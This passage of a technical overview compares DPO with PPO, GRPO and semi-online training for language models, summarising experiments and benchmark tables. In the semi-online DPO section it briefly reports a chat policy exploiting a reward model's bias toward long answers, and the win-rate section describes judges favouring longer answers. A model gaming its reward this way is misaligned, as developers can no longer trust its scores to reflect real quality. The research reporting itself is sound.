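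### Data matters more than the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came closest to holding everything but the algorithm fixed. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both DPO and PPO on five sets of comparisons. PPO used only prompts from the dataset its reward model was trained on, so it had no prompts that DPO lacked. The starting model averaged 56.8 across tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

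| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on Stack Exchange answers | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, labelled by AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by AI on separate qualities | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO every time, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of data made a far larger difference. With DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

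PPO's advantage varied by skill. It beat DPO by 2.9 points on programming and 1.3 on reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO.

A better reward model improved PPO's results only slightly. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the starting model's score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for a 13-billion-parameter one. But PPO with the larger reward model averaged 62.8, only 0.6 more than with the smaller one, and most of that gain came from school mathematics.

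The methods ranked in the same order on a model built from Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, PPO scored 64.9 and PPO with the larger reward model scored 65.8. Meta had preferred DPO for its own Llama 3 models, but Meta's recipe also used fresh answers and a reward model, so it did not test DPO on a fixed dataset.

### What fresh answers add

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, including the loss, the reward model and the source of the answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online training, which uses answers the policy writes as it learns, with offline training, which uses a fixed set. They used the IPO loss for both to isolate the effect of the answers' source. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large model stood in for human judgement, and a smaller model trained on its labels judged the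 online answers.

The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, not at equal compute. Online training generally did better than offline training at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers had searched more widely for good offline settings. They then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

Online training might do better because it sees more varied answers. To check this, the researchers saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run exactly. The policy trained on the shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the ordinary fixed dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The answers were evidently more useful to the policy at the stage of training that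 produced them.

Offline training on pairs of better answers, generated by the finished online policy, improved only slightly on the SFT model. It worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, which is where training starts.

The online policies wrote better answers but were worse at ranking them. When the researchers used the policies to rank the pairs in the fixed dataset, offline policies were right 60–70% of the time and online ones only about half the time. The gap in answer quality also remained on most datasets when the researchers trained the policies only to imitate the better answer. It narrowed slowly with larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, but did not disappear.

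### When judging is easier than writing

These results are puzzling because the labels for the fresh answers come from a model trained on the old comparisons, so they add no information about people's preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, where both methods find the best solution to their training problem and the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy. The result holds however few comparisons there are.

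In practice, the researchers still found a gap. They trained small open models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both online and offline training. For the online version, they trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The online version beat ordinary DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. Online training also improved a policy that had already been through DPO, with no new human labels. Tripling the number of prompts led to almost no further improvement.

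Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, you can judge a route just by checking that it avoids the walls and reaches the exit, and a few examples might teach that rule. A policy that finds the exit from anywhere in a maze of 100 squares must learn the right direction for every square. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning can then find the directions by trial and error. DPO has to learn the directions straight from the comparisons.

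The argument depends on two premises: that the reward is simpler than the best policy, and that training needs fewer examples to find simple rules, even in a large network. The second matters because reward models are often as large as policies and could in principle learn something just as complicated. In tests on summarization, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

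If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by at most about one point. Second, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by its overlap with one written by a person. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this second test.

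The results of both tests could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them. With ROUGE-L, the reward model is not given the human summary used to compute the score, so its labels may have been too poor to help. The explanation has held up in more tests than its rivals, but the experiments do not rule those out. The researchers expect online training to have a larger advantage on agent tasks, where a model has to plan many steps but success can be easy to check.

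In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found experimentally that a separate preference model judged answers more accurately than the one implicit in a DPO policy, even with the same starting model and data. They then replaced the labellers' verdicts with the separate model's probabilities, without generating any new answers.

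Ordinary DPO keeps widening the margin between two answers even if the preference model gives the labeller's choice only a 60% chance of being better. With that probability as the target, the best margin is about 0.41, as in the Pell Grant example. In practice the method mixes the preference model's probabilities with the labellers' choices, in case the model is wrong. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time, so a developer may be able to get much of the benefit of a reward model without generating fresh answers.

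### Refreshing the answers now and then

Fresh answers also help on their own. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often DPO's answers came from an up-to-date policy. Even the offline version used answers from the starting model, and the same reward model or answer checker labelled the answers in every version, so better labelling can't explain the differences between the DPO rows below. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and GPT-4o judged the two chat tests.

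| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, answers never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, policy copied every 100 updates | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| DPO, policy copied every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, policy copied every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, policy copied every update | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

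In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates was as good as refreshing after every update. Chat needed more frequent refreshing, and even refreshing every 10 updates left a gap on Arena-Hard. This fits a smaller result from Tang and colleagues, who found that shuffling online data did harm only when the shuffling was heavy.

The middle course, which the researchers call semi-online, mainly saves waiting time. As in asynchronous reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generate answers don't have to stop for every update, and can process all the prompts for the next 10 or 100 updates in parallel. How much time this saves depends on the software. DPO also takes less memory than GRPO because it trains on only two answers per prompt instead of a larger group.

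Semi-online DPO gives up much of DPO's simplicity, because it needs a reward model or a checker and has to generate answers throughout training. It also has problems familiar from PPO. Training sometimes diverged suddenly. In mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed increased the risk that answers would become extremely short. In chat, the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers, so the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

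### Rankings that change with model size

Li (2026) ran about 240 small experiments for *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, using the same software throughout and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows some of the scores on school mathematics.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
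| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| A version of GRPO | 58.0% | Not tested |

GRPO scored highest on the smaller model, 8.9 points above DPO but only 3.6 above SFT on correct worked solutions. SimPO went from last place to first as the model grew. In a separate test of 20 versions of DPO on the smaller model, none was significantly better than the original.

Much of the variation in scores comes from formatting, because the strict marking in the table requires the answer in a particular form. With more lenient marking, SFT gains 3.9 points at the larger size and SimPO loses 4.9, so both end up at roughly 80–81%. On harder mathematics problems, the methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. A large gap on one test can therefore reflect how well each method taught the required format rather than how much mathematics it taught.

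Online training is particularly good at enforcing a format because the policy loses reward when it breaks the rules. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a narrow example, where a model had to write sound settings in a fixed syntax. After DPO training with a low KL coefficient, the model stopped following the syntax. After GRPO training, it followed the syntax in every test answer, even with no KL penalty, because a malformed answer earned a reward of −1.

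Results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones. The largest policy that Xu and colleagues trained had less than a tenth as many parameters as Meta's largest Llama 3. The scores for Olmo 3 32B don't directly compare DPO with reinforcement learning either, because its reinforcement learning came after DPO instead of starting from the same model as DPO.

### The gap by type of task

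One way to compare these experiments is by the share of reinforcement learning's improvement that offline DPO achieved. If DPO raises a model's score from 50 to 55 and PPO raises it from 50 to 60, DPO's share is half.

| Task | Start | Offline DPO | PPO or GRPO | DPO's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, simulated judges | 36.7 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 100% | Dubois and colleagues |
| Chat, AlpacaEval 2 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 27% | Lanchantin and colleagues |
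| Average of general tests, UltraFeedback data | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 78% | Ivison and colleagues |
| Safe answers, filtered data | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 92% | Xu and colleagues |
| Mathematics, Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.1 | 59% | Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Programming contests | 15.2 | 0.0 | 22.4 | None | Xu and colleagues |

The results are most consistent on programming, where PPO was clearly ahead in both studies that tested it. Online training also led in mathematics, though its lead varied with the model and the scoring method. On safety, DPO came close once the researchers had removed unsuitable pairs, but it became less helpful. Tests of factual knowledge hardly distinguish the methods, because preference training barely changes the scores. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, every model stayed within about a point of the SFT model.

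The comparison is least settled for chat. The two chat rows are based on different reward models, prompts and judges, and DPO's share of the improvement ranges from about a quarter to all of it. Chat is also the task closest to the original purpose of RLHF, and the one where researchers rely most on win rates.

### How far to trust a win rate

Win rates can rank training methods reliably even though individual judgements are noisy. In the *AlpacaFarm* experiments, a simulated judge agreed with the majority of human judges only 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. But the simulated and human rankings of models had a correlation of 0.98, because random errors mostly cancel out over 805 prompts.

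The human and simulated judges shared a bias towards longer answers, which people preferred 62% of the time and the simulated judges 64%, and both favoured answers with lists. Human judges gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%, after the researchers asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Without that instruction, and with slightly different AI judges, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and the PPO model's was 44%.

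Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. When the researchers asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied that the German people did. The model trained with PPO on human comparisons wrote a much fuller history, but it wrongly described Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, as the city's mayor. A judge in a hurry could easily prefer the longer answer.

A model's win rate can also rise while its other skills get worse. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model only on chat, its score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0 to 62.8, but its score on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, scored 43.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 67.2 on Math500. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided the drop on Math500. Ivison and colleagues saw a similar conflict during long PPO runs, when AlpacaEval scores kept rising after scores for mathematics and following precise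 instructions had started to fall.

Human votes can't safely replace separate tests of safety. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model with DPO on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.8, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. With votes from 2024, the safety score fell to 58.1. The researchers suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. A developer who evaluated the model with the same kind of votes could mistake the fall in safety for an improvement.
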